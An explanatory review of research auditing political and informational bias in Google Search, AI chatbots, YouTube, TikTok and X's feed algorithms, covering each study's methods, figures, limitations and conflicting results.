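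Scores for whole websites also don't measure the wording of individual pages. *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) used a list of partisan terms to compare the short extracts under Google's links with the web pages they came from. The extracts were generally more partisan than the full pages, for both left-leaning and right-leaning queries.

### Comparing candidates, and a large null result

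Auditors can avoid having to define neutrality by comparing search results for one party's politicians with results for the other's. Diakopoulos and colleagues did this in an early set of case studies and found a higher proportion of negative articles in results for Republican candidates. In *Search Media and Elections*, Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2019) made the comparison on a much larger scale, but examined which sources appeared rather than whether the articles were negative. They collected more than 4 million links from daily searches over the six months before the 2018 midterm elections, and found "virtually no difference" in the partisanship of sources between searches for Democrats and Republicans.

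A null result from 4 million links is much less likely to be due to a lack of data than one from a small sample. However, the comparison would not detect a preference for left-leaning sources that applied equally to every candidate, because the two sets of results would still match.

Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for Elected Officials*, found a similar result when they searched for members of the House of Representatives daily from all 435 congressional districts and Washington, DC, in the last four months of 2020. Across 20.1 million pages of results, they found no significant difference in partisanship according to the member they searched for. Seven websites, including Twitter and Wikipedia, supplied 64.2% of all results. That concentration may explain much of the similarity, since a score based on websites cannot vary much when the same few sites dominate every page. However,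 Makhortykh (2025), in *Search engines in polarized media environment*, audited Google and Bing before the 2024 elections and warned that they could contribute to polarization, or at least to people's perception of it.

### What users see and what they choose

All of these comparisons leave out the user's own choices. A conservative who reads mostly conservative news may do so because Google offers little else, or may pass over other sources that Google did offer. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature* in 2023) measured both what Google showed people and what they chose to read. Volunteers installed an extension that saved the results on their screens, and the researchers also collected records of which results the volunteers clicked and which pages they visited anywhere on the web.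 The extension saved 105,327 pages of results from 276 people around the 2018 election and 227,659 pages from 459 people in 2020.

Using the audience scores, the researchers calculated the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat at each stage:

| News sources | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Clicked on in Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
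| Visited anywhere on the web | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in what Google showed people was not much larger than the difference in slant between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, while the gap in what they visited equaled the difference between Fox News and Breitbart. Most of the small gap in what Google showed them disappeared once the researchers controlled for demographics and search terms. Unreliable news followed a similar pattern. In 2020 it appeared on 0.72% of the average participant's result pages and made up 1.86% of the news they visited, and about 12% of participants accounted for 90% of those visits.

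This is the strongest evidence against a partisan filter bubble on Google, because it comes from what real people saw during ordinary use, including people with years of search history. It is still observational, since nobody assigned participants their politics or their queries. People who agree to install tracking software also may not be typical. According to Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude*, the researchers cautioned that their findings did not necessarily make Google's algorithms "normatively unproblematic". A search engine could do very well on this test while showing both parties the same misleading page.

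### AI-written answers and chatbots

Search engines increasingly answer questions themselves. An early example was Google's featured snippets, which display a passage from a web page above the links. *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* cites an audit that found these snippets often likely to mislead people looking up their representative. Google now also puts AI-written summaries on its results pages, and many people take their questions to a chatbot instead. The obvious baseline for such answers is the truth, so an auditor has to establish the correct answers first and can no longer judge by averaging the scores of the sites on a page.

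US abortion law is a hard test for chatbots because the correct answer depends on the state, the week of pregnancy and the reason for the abortion, and it keeps changing. In their 2025 pilot study, *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, Encarnación and Metaxa put six questions modeled on Reddit posts to two chatbots, one running GPT-4o and the other Gemini 1.5 Flash. They asked each question three times for each of three states, Alabama, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and checked the answers against legal and policy sources. Of the 108 long answers, 34% contained false or misleading statements and 45% left out relevant rules. ChatGPT, for example, invented a 24-hour waiting period in New Jersey.

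Metaxa's group followed this with a study of all 50 states, presented in 2026. The researchers built a dataset of the law by state, procedure, week of pregnancy and exception, then scored thousands of answers from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude against that dataset. Penn Engineering reports that average accuracy was about 78%, ranging from 44% in North Dakota to 99% in Vermont. Metaxa calls the pattern a "double burden", because people in the states with the most restrictions also get the least accurate information about them. Combining its error rates with pregnancy data, the group estimated conservatively that more than 1.3 million people could be getting wrong answers at any given time, though it did not count how many people chatbots had actually misled.

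In the pilot, the pattern between states was reversed. New Jersey, which has no restrictions, had the most wrong answers, and Alabama, which has a near-total ban, had the most correct yes-or-no answers. Three states and six questions are too few to outweigh the later study, but the reversal shows how much a state's score can depend on the questions. The pilot asked whether restrictions and waiting periods existed, so a chatbot that always answered "yes" would do better in Alabama than in New Jersey. In the full study, a chatbot that always treated abortion as legal would probably score very well in Vermont, even with no information about Vermont law. The 99% may therefore partly reflect easier questions.

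Other recent tests of chatbots have found frequent errors, although the testers disclosed less about their methods. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI also reported that 90% of election answers failed, but that figure combines accuracy with bias and choice of sources, which are much harder to score.

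Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, put two questions to five AI models in August 2025 for *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical "Abortion Pill Reversal"*. All five answered at least one question by directing the user to a hotline that promotes an unproven treatment for reversing a medication abortion. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots Give Harmful Tip to Users Seeking Abortion Reversal* (2025) identified the companies as OpenAI, Google, Meta, Perplexity and xAI. The test shows that the referral happens, but two questions are too few to estimate how often.

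Some reproductive-rights groups have stopped waiting for the companies to act. Salon (2026) reported that they are rewriting their web pages so that language models will pick up the correct information, much as businesses have long tailored their sites to rank well on Google. The people who run the hotline can use the same technique.

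## YouTube and TikTok: where video recommendations lead

A search engine responds to queries, but a video platform also suggests what to watch next, and YouTube usually plays its top suggestion automatically. YouTube has said that recommendations account for 70% of viewing time. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube may be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". The worry is that successive suggestions lead viewers down a "rabbit hole" from ordinary politics toward white nationalism or conspiracy theories.

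In 2019 YouTube changed its system to recommend less "borderline" content. Outsiders cannot rerun the old algorithm, so readers need to know an audit's date as well as its method to interpret its results.

### The routes that recommendations open

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) was the first large attempt to measure whether YouTube viewers move toward more extreme channels. The researchers sorted 281 channels into three communities and added 68 media channels for comparison. The mildest community was the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of academics and podcast hosts, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss subjects like race and IQ. The "alt-lite" flirts with white nationalist ideas but disowns them, while the "alt-right" openly supports them.

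YouTube does not publish what each person watches, but comments are public, so the researchers collected 72 million comments from almost 6 million users. They followed people who had commented only on videos from the two milder communities. Of those who fit this description in 2017 and could still be tracked in 2018, about 12%, or more than 60,000 people, went on to comment on an alt-right video, compared with about 5% of people who had commented only on media channels. Roughly 40% of alt-right commenters in 2018 had once commented only on the milder communities.

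This is good evidence that part of the audience moved, but it does not show that the algorithm caused the move. Creators from different communities appear on one another's shows, and their viewers may follow them. Alt-right channels also published relatively little before 2016, so early fans of the milder channels had few alt-right videos to comment on.

To examine the algorithm, the researchers collected more than 2 million recommendations between May and July 2019, without logging in. They then simulated a viewer taking random walks of five steps from one recommended channel to another. Starting from the alt-lite, the viewer reached an alt-right channel in about one walk in 25 when following the related channels that YouTube listed on channel pages. When following the recommendations shown beside videos, the viewer reached one in about one walk in 2,000, even though the simulation left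 out the many recommendations that led to channels outside the study.

These walks show that a route existed, but they reveal little about what YouTube would have recommended to someone who already liked such videos, because the simulated viewer had no watch history. The researchers declined to make bold claims about the algorithm's role. *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022), which covers research on YouTube, likewise concluded only that the recommender "can facilitate pathways to problematic content".

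In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues gave 100,000 simulated viewers, or sock puppets, a viewing history. Each puppet watched 100 videos of one political slant for 30 seconds apiece. The researchers scored each video from −1 to 1 by the politics of its Twitter audience, and counted a score of 0.6 or above as "very right". Robertson and colleagues had scored websites in a similar way, but Haroon and colleagues judged people's politics by which prominent accounts they followed. After this training, each puppet recorded its homepage, then followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for 20 steps.

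The homepage recommendations matched the puppets' training. The top recommendation was very left for 58% of the very-left puppets and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones, although some videos from the other side also appeared. Along the trail, the number of very-right videos recommended to the very-right puppets rose by 37% from start to end, with no similar increase for the very-left puppets.

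The videos themselves hardly became more extreme, with the average slant for very-right puppets rising from 0.77 to 0.79. But that average covers only videos already in the very-right category, so it had little room to rise.

The researchers also checked the recommendations against published lists of extremist, conspiratorial and otherwise problematic channels. The share from these channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of the puppets encountered at least one. The last figure is much higher because small chances add up over a long trail. If each of 20 steps has an independent 2% chance of leading to a listed channel, about 33% of puppets (1 − 0.98²⁰) will encounter one. The lists were also broad enough to include socialist and religious conservative channels.

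*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of this work, stated that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". In the published version, the researchers dropped that claim and reported no meaningful increase in ideological extremity.

### Separating the viewer from the recommender

Unlike real people, the puppets accepted every suggestion. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) studied real viewers instead. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that logged the pages they visited and saved the recommendations YouTube showed them. The researchers used lists by scholars, journalists and advocacy groups to identify 322 "alternative" channels, including Joe Rogan's, and 290 extremist ones.

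Only 15% of participants watched anything from an alternative channel and 6% anything from an extremist one. A mere 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. To count rabbit holes, Chen and colleagues added four conditions one after another:

| The participant... | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
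| and the video came from a more extreme type of channel than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| and did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| and did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Rabbit holes were rare by this definition. Most views of extremist videos (84.7%) came from people who had already chosen to subscribe to at least one extremist channel. Viewing was also heaviest among people who had given hostile answers about women in a survey two years earlier.

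The last two conditions exclude subscribers because they have already asked for such videos. But a recommendation may have led them to subscribe, perhaps before the 2019 changes, so the researchers treat their count as a lower bound. If just 3% of YouTube's more than 250 million American users had the same experience, that would be over 7 million people.

Researchers also can't tell from these records what the participants would have watched if they had let YouTube choose. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment to find out, described in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They extracted sequences of 120 watched videos from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. For each person they selected, they ran four bots, each logged in to its own account.

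In the first phase, all four bots watched the person's first 60 videos in order, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. In the second phase, the control bot watched the 60 videos that the person had actually watched next. The other three, the counterfactual bots, stopped copying and took only what YouTube recommended. One always chose the top video in the sidebar, another chose at random from the sidebar's top 30, and the third chose at random from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers then calculated

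preference = average score of the control bot's videos − average score of a counterfactual bot's videos,

where a higher score is further right.

In an invented example, the person's next 60 videos average 0.20 and the bot following the top recommendation averages 0.10. An ordinary sock-puppet audit would measure only the bot's 0.10 and correctly report that YouTube recommends right-leaning videos to this person. Comparing that bot with the control bot shows that the person's own viewing was 0.10 further right, so relying on the recommendations would have made it more moderate. The bots had identical histories up to the 60th video, so a different past cannot explain the gap. Because YouTube's recommendations also vary by chance, the researchers repeated most of the runs.

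They did this for 125 viewing histories, 93 of them from a far-right group that made up about 1% of all the histories. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real viewers had, though the difference was small for centrist viewers. Each far-right video in the first phase widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so 30 would add 0.06 to 0.09, or about one standard deviation of the scores. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

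The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a user's viewing changes. Bots followed a far-right viewer's history for either 30 or 120 videos and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos of the switch, regardless of the length of the earlier phase. The homepage adapted more slowly, especially after the longer far-right history, and still showed a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch.

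The main weakness of the design is that its measure of "preference" also reflects YouTube's influence. The real person chose those later 60 videos while looking at YouTube's recommendations, and years of earlier recommendations may have shaped their taste. The experiment therefore compares ordinary use of YouTube with complete reliance on its recommendations, and cannot show what people would watch on YouTube without a recommender. The bots also could not imitate someone who picks the most extreme video from a mostly moderate list.

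The study also had practical limits. The viewing histories came only from desktop computers, the researchers compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and they gave every video on a channel the same score. The average could also hide a minority of viewers whom the recommendations pushed toward extremes.

### Which findings conflict

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that many commenters had moved toward the alt-right by 2018, while Chen and colleagues found few rabbit holes in 2020. Both findings can be right if the 2019 changes worked, the most susceptible viewers had already subscribed, or people had moved for reasons other than recommendations, but the two datasets are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

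The sock-puppet audit found partisan recommendations, while the counterfactual-bot audit found a moderating effect. These findings seem to conflict more directly, but the audits used different baselines. Haroon and colleagues compared the recommendations with a neutral feed, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared them with what the viewer was already watching.

Haroon and colleagues used puppet accounts to measure how closely the slant of YouTube's homepage recommendations followed the slant of the videos used to train the accounts. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match, the result was 0.58 for the top recommendation and 0.36 for the top eight. The recommendations therefore leaned the same way as the viewing history, but less strongly.

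Haroon and colleagues found that the share of problematic channels rose deeper in the trail, whereas Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no drift toward extremes. These results are compatible, because the average slant can stay flat while a rare kind of channel goes from 1.2% to 2.5% of recommendations. The puppets were also logged out, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in test runs that YouTube personalizes differently for logged-out viewers.

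Audits disagree most clearly about which political side YouTube favors. Haroon and colleagues trained about 30 puppets on equal numbers of very-left and very-right videos and got heavily right-leaning recommendations. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit that used 360 bots with their own accounts, reached the opposite conclusion. The two teams classified videos differently and gave their bots different histories. Neither claim about YouTube's overall lean deserves much confidence until someone applies both measures to the same recommendations.

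None of these audits measured whether videos change anyone's mind. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* tested that on real people and reported that slanted recommendations did little to polarize them in the short term.

### Do scripted puppets behave like people?

Chen and colleagues object that controlled experiments and random walks lack "ecological validity", meaning they do not resemble real use. Mainstream news, alternative and extremist channels together supplied only about 7% of the videos their participants watched, whereas the puppets that Haroon and colleagues trained watched only politics and news, for exactly 30 seconds a video, and never ignored a recommendation.

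Haroon and colleagues reply that a trained puppet is a compromise between a simulated viewer with no history and a real person. Auditors can attribute a puppet's recommendations to the history they gave it, which they cannot do with a real viewer.

The reply works better for some claims than for others. A puppet with a partisan watch history is enough to show that YouTube recommends partisan videos to accounts with such a history. The puppet would also have to choose videos as people do to predict how many people will encounter an extremist channel. Haroon and colleagues accept this and describe their results as what would happen if users followed the recommendations, so the 36.1% figure is not an estimate for human viewers.

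Counterfactual bots start with histories from real people, but their later choices still follow a script. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) call scripted puppets "flat" and let a language model choose each puppet's actions instead.

### Children's videos in Kyrgyzstan

The dispute over radicalization concerns American politics, and few auditors have asked what people elsewhere fear from YouTube. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) started from the concerns of parents in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, who believed YouTube was encouraging their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. Russian was a required school subject in Soviet times, and since independence the government and language activists have tried to promote Kyrgyz.

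The researchers used sock puppets to run popular searches, half in Russian and half in Kyrgyz, and to browse YouTube's recommendations. Research assistants in Bishkek then labeled the languages in 10,741 videos. YouTube favored Russian-language videos, most strongly for search terms related to children's interests. Puppets that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons tended to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new users. The results were similar in Bishkek and in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian.

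A larger supply of Russian videos could explain the general skew, but it does not so easily explain why watching Kyrgyz cartoons would reduce the number of Kyrgyz recommendations. Perhaps YouTube's recommendations depend more on the videos being cartoons than on their language, and most of the cartoons it has are in Russian. Parents have reason to care about the result whatever its cause, and the researchers looked for ways parents could change it. Several habits significantly reduced the share of Russian videos, including sharing a device between generations instead of giving children their own phones.

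Escher and colleagues repeated the audit in Algeria, where the former colonial language is French. YouTube most often recommended Quran recitations, and the researchers decided they could not interpret this without knowing what worried people there.

### TikTok's feed and its controls

TikTok users have less say in what they watch, because TikTok selects most of it through the "For You" feed. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, audited this feed for 27 weeks. Each week they set up 21 phones with new accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos on the first day and then up to 1,200 recommended videos over the next six days. The 323 successful runs yielded more than 280,000 recommendations.

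Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos that matched their politics than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Videos attacking the account's own party made up most of that second difference. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican ones at 5.8%. Videos praising the other party were about equally rare for both, at 2.9% and 2.3%.

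These figures show a difference in what the accounts received, but not its cause. Ibrahim and colleagues tried 48 models that based recommendations only on public measures of popularity, such as likes and follower counts, and none produced a skew as large as the real one. TikTok may still have had more anti-Democratic videos to recommend. The scoring also counts any attack on Democrats as favoring Republicans, so a left-wing complaint about President Biden's foreign policy would add to the skew.

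The starting videos also differed. Eight of the 12 Democratic source accounts belonged to officeholders, while the Republican accounts tended to belong to independent creators, and TikTok may treat the audiences of officeholders and creators differently. Finally, the researchers could classify only videos with English transcripts, which made up less than a quarter of the total.

TikTok has a "Not Interested" button for rejecting videos. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether it works. They used the mobile app, while earlier auditors had mostly used the website. They cloned an account by replaying its viewing history to TikTok from a new account, and showed that the feed treated the copies alike. They could then give different instructions to accounts with the same history, as with the counterfactual bots.

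They ran the test five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. An account first searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic in full and skipping the rest. The researchers cloned this account and split the copies into two groups for another 200 videos. One group skipped everything, and the other watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested". For the last 200 videos, half of each group carried on as before and half went back to watching the topic. Separate accounts that skipped everything from the start provided the baseline.

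Skipping videos and pressing "Not Interested" both reduced the number of videos on the topic. The button usually worked better, even though the accounts that used it had first watched each video, which TikTok normally treats as a sign of interest. But users may never find the button, because they have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to reach it.

The effect often didn't last. When accounts went back to watching the topic, many of their feeds filled up with it again, which Kaplan and colleagues call a "relapse". This happened more often for cooking and fitness than for sports betting. It is not obviously a fault, since the accounts were watching the videos, and a person who had regained an interest in cooking might be pleased. But for someone trying to give up gambling, getting more betting videos after a moment of weakness would be a serious problem, even if it happens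 less often.

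## X's feed: one algorithm audited by several methods

Until 2016, Twitter showed people posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. It then began ranking posts with machine-learning models that predict whether a user will like, repost or reply to each one, and adding some posts from accounts the user does not follow. Users could still choose the chronological feed, which gives auditors a baseline that YouTube and Google Search do not offer. Auditors can use it to measure amplification, which is how much more often content appears in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

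Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023. Researchers audited the feed before and after the sale, so their findings may differ because of changes to the platform as well as differences in method.

### Twitter's own experiment

When Twitter introduced ranking, it kept a random 1% of its users on the chronological feed so that its engineers could see what the algorithm changed. A team working for Twitter later audited the algorithm by comparing this control group with a random 4% of users who had the ranked feed (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*). The control group included nearly 2 million daily active users.

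The researchers counted a post as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. For any set of posts, such as everything written by one party's legislators, they calculated

amplification = (*r* / 4*c* − 1) × 100%,

where *r* is the number of people in the ranked group who saw at least one of the posts that day, and *c* is the same number for the control group. The 4 is there because the ranked group is four times as large. If 1,200 people in the ranked group and 200 in the control group saw a party's posts, amplification is 1,200 / 800 − 1, or 50%. (The full formula adds small constants so that it still works when *c* is zero.)

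The study covered 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party, and in six of the seven countries it helped the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where reach rose by 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. The difference in Germany was not significant. Parties on the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

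The partisan gap disappeared when the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately. Both results can be true, because a party's reach counts each reader once, however many of its politicians that reader sees. Suppose two politicians from the same party each reach 100 different people on the chronological feed and 200 on the ranked one, an amplification of 100% each. If their new audiences do not overlap, the party's reach grows from 200 people to 400, which is also 100%. If 100 people see both politicians, the party reaches only 300, and its amplification is 50%. Ranking increased the reach of right-wing parties by a larger percentage than that of left-wing parties, but there is no evidence that it gave the typical right-wing politician a bigger boost than the typical left-wing one.

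For American news, the researchers examined about 100 million posts that linked to articles and used two outside ratings of each outlet's slant. With ratings from the company AllSides, the most right-wing outlets gained slightly more than the most left-wing ones. With ratings from Ad Fontes Media, the most left-wing outlets gained clearly less than the rest, and the other categories differed little.

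Random assignment makes this experiment the best evidence of what ranking did to the reach of political posts. Many people in the control group had also spent years on the chronological feed, so the comparison includes slow effects, such as changes in whom people follow. However, the control group still saw posts that users of the ranked feed had discovered and reposted, which probably made the measured differences too small. The experiment also does not explain the gap between parties. Parties use Twitter differently, and a model that predicts engagement could rank one party's style of posting higher without any information about the party's politics.

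Only Twitter could run this experiment, and several of its departments, including public policy and communications, had to approve the paper. The researchers report that none of the reviewers asked for changes.

### What users saw and what they wanted

Outside researchers have no permanent control group, but they can collect ranked and chronological feeds from the same person. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), with 806 American users in February 2023, four months after Musk took over. A browser extension saved the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed, and at the same time the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in a mixed order.

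The ranked posts were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side than the chronological posts, by 0.24 standard deviations on each measure. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. People felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked posts than after reading the chronological ones.

Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see posts like the ones in their feeds. Participants rated the posts chosen by the ranking algorithm slightly higher overall than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated the political posts it chose lower (by 0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, so the political posts that hold people's attention differ from those they say they want.

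The researchers also simulated a feed of the ten posts each person said they wanted most. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed, mainly because it left out posts from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opposing side remained about as common. The simulation had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, so it could include civil posts from opponents only if the two feeds had already shown them.

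This design removes differences between people by comparing each participant with themselves. It cannot remove the algorithm's past influence on the chronological feed, because people may follow accounts they found through the ranked feed. It also covers only one point in time, and the survey made people consider posts that many would normally scroll past.

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reused the data to study which accounts gained exposure from ranking. They matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones and counted how many saw each account in their chronological and ranked feeds. Ranking increased exposure to right-leaning accounts among Democrats, Republicans and independents. News organizations such as the Associated Press and *The New York Times* were among the accounts that lost the most exposure. Musk's own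 account gained the most, appearing in 94 participants' chronological feeds and 179 participants' ranked feeds.

The researchers then tried to separate politics from behavior with a regression on 2,667 accounts. Accounts gained more if they posted more "agitating" content, meaning posts that stir up conflict, and if Musk had replied to them or reposted them. When the regression controlled for these and other traits, right-leaning accounts no longer gained more than neutral ones. Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that right-leaning accounts probably benefited from their behavior and Musk's attention, not from their politics as such.

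The regression supports only part of that conclusion. Left-leaning accounts still lost ground relative to neutral ones after the same adjustments, so a gap between left and right remained. Musk also interacted with about twice as many right-leaning accounts as expected by chance. If his attention is one way the platform favored the right, controlling for it removes part of the bias the audit is meant to find.

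### Whether the feed changes attitudes

A difference in what people see matters more if it changes what they think. In a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, academics working with Meta moved users from the ranked feed to a chronological one and detected no effect on their political attitudes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*, tested both that switch and the reverse, from a chronological feed to the ranked one.

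Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on the assigned feed. The final sample was 4,965 people, about a quarter of whom were already using the chronological feed. Researchers can randomize the feed without X's cooperation because anyone can change the setting. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) recommends that outsiders without a platform's cooperation draw only correlational conclusions, which is too strict for X.

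Among people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index of all such attitudes moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed party allegiance or hostility toward the other party.

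The accounts people followed may explain this. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows these accounts and sees their posts in the chronological feed, so much of the algorithm's influence may remain. If this is right, the Facebook and Instagram result shows that turning off an algorithm does not quickly undo its effects, not that the algorithm had none.

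The evidence is stronger for the effect of switching the algorithm on than for this asymmetry. Researchers assigned the new feed at random, but people had chosen their original feed themselves. Those who had actively chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated on average, and may also have differed in ways nobody measured. Adjusting for the measured differences did not change the result. The shift seemed to occur mostly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to establish this firmly.

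Switching feeds changes all of the content at once, whereas Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only participants' exposure to one kind of post. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their ranked feed before they saw it. A language model scored each political post on eight traits, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved posts with at least four of these traits down the feed for one group and inserted extra posts of this kind for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed in their original order.

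After a week, participants who had seen fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their controls, and those who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare the size of each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Both interventions also changed how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but not the emotions they recalled afterward.

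This experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, isolates a cause that an ordinary audit cannot. It does not measure the effect of X's algorithm, because the researchers designed the changes to the feed themselves. This may also be why the changes affected people's feelings toward the other party, while switching between X's two feeds in the study by Gauthier and colleagues did not. Moving posts down the feed cut exposure to the targeted kind by 91%, a far more focused change than switching feeds, and the experiment took place during an election campaign.

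### New accounts and AI agents

Sock puppets can show how X treats a user it has no data on, which is hard to test in experiments with real people. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 sock puppets for six weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Some followed left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced sets of politicians and news outlets, while 30 followed nobody. None of them liked or replied to anything.

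The researchers studied posts from accounts that the puppets did not follow. A chronological feed contains almost none of these posts, so the researchers used the balanced puppets as the baseline. Partisan puppets saw more from their own side and less from the other than balanced puppets did. Among the 20 accounts that X showed most to puppets following nobody, right-leaning accounts received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13%. This shows how X treated new users but not why, since popular accounts may have leaned right at the time.

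Passive puppets also give the algorithm little to learn from. The language-model puppets of Morosini and colleagues did react to posts. The researchers wrote 14 personas for GPT-4o, basing traits such as age and education on census data and political views on a Pew Research Center typology. GPT-4o ran 80 accounts with each persona, for a total of 1,120.

The 80 accounts behaved according to the same instructions but did not all look the same to X. Twenty had a profile that matched the persona. Another 20 appeared to be in a different place, 20 had a different age, and 20 had a display name suggesting a different gender. The researchers wanted to measure

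Δ = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*₁, π] − E[*Y* | *S* = *s*₀, π].

Here *Y* is an outcome, such as the share of toxic posts an account receives, and E is its average. *S* is the signal visible to the platform, such as an age of 55 (*s*₁) or 25 (*s*₀). π is the behavioral policy, the rule that determines what an account likes, follows or ignores. Δ is the average change in what X shows an account when its profile changes but its behavioral policy stays the same.

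Comparing real 55-year-olds with real 25-year-olds would change π as well as age, because the two groups click on different things. Suppose the older users received 8% toxic posts and the younger ones 5%. Some of the 3-point gap could come from X's response to their ages, and some from their own clicks. If accounts with the same persona but different ages received 6% and 5%, the response to the age signal would be 1 point. The design keeps the rule constant, but the accounts' actions can still differ. An account that receives more toxic posts has more of them to like, which may bring in still more. Δ includes that feedback.

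The experiment ran from November 5 to 28, 2024. Each agent first chose accounts to follow from X's suggestions, then had eight browsing sessions a day, split equally between the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. The agent could like each post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The agents recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts.

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Relative change in For You | Left-leaning agents | Right-leaning agents |
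|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

*Not statistically distinguishable from no change.

These are relative changes, so the 39.2% increase in toxic posts means a rise from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. Right-leaning posts increased by about the same proportion for agents on both sides, which would not happen if the algorithm simply gave users more of what they agreed with.

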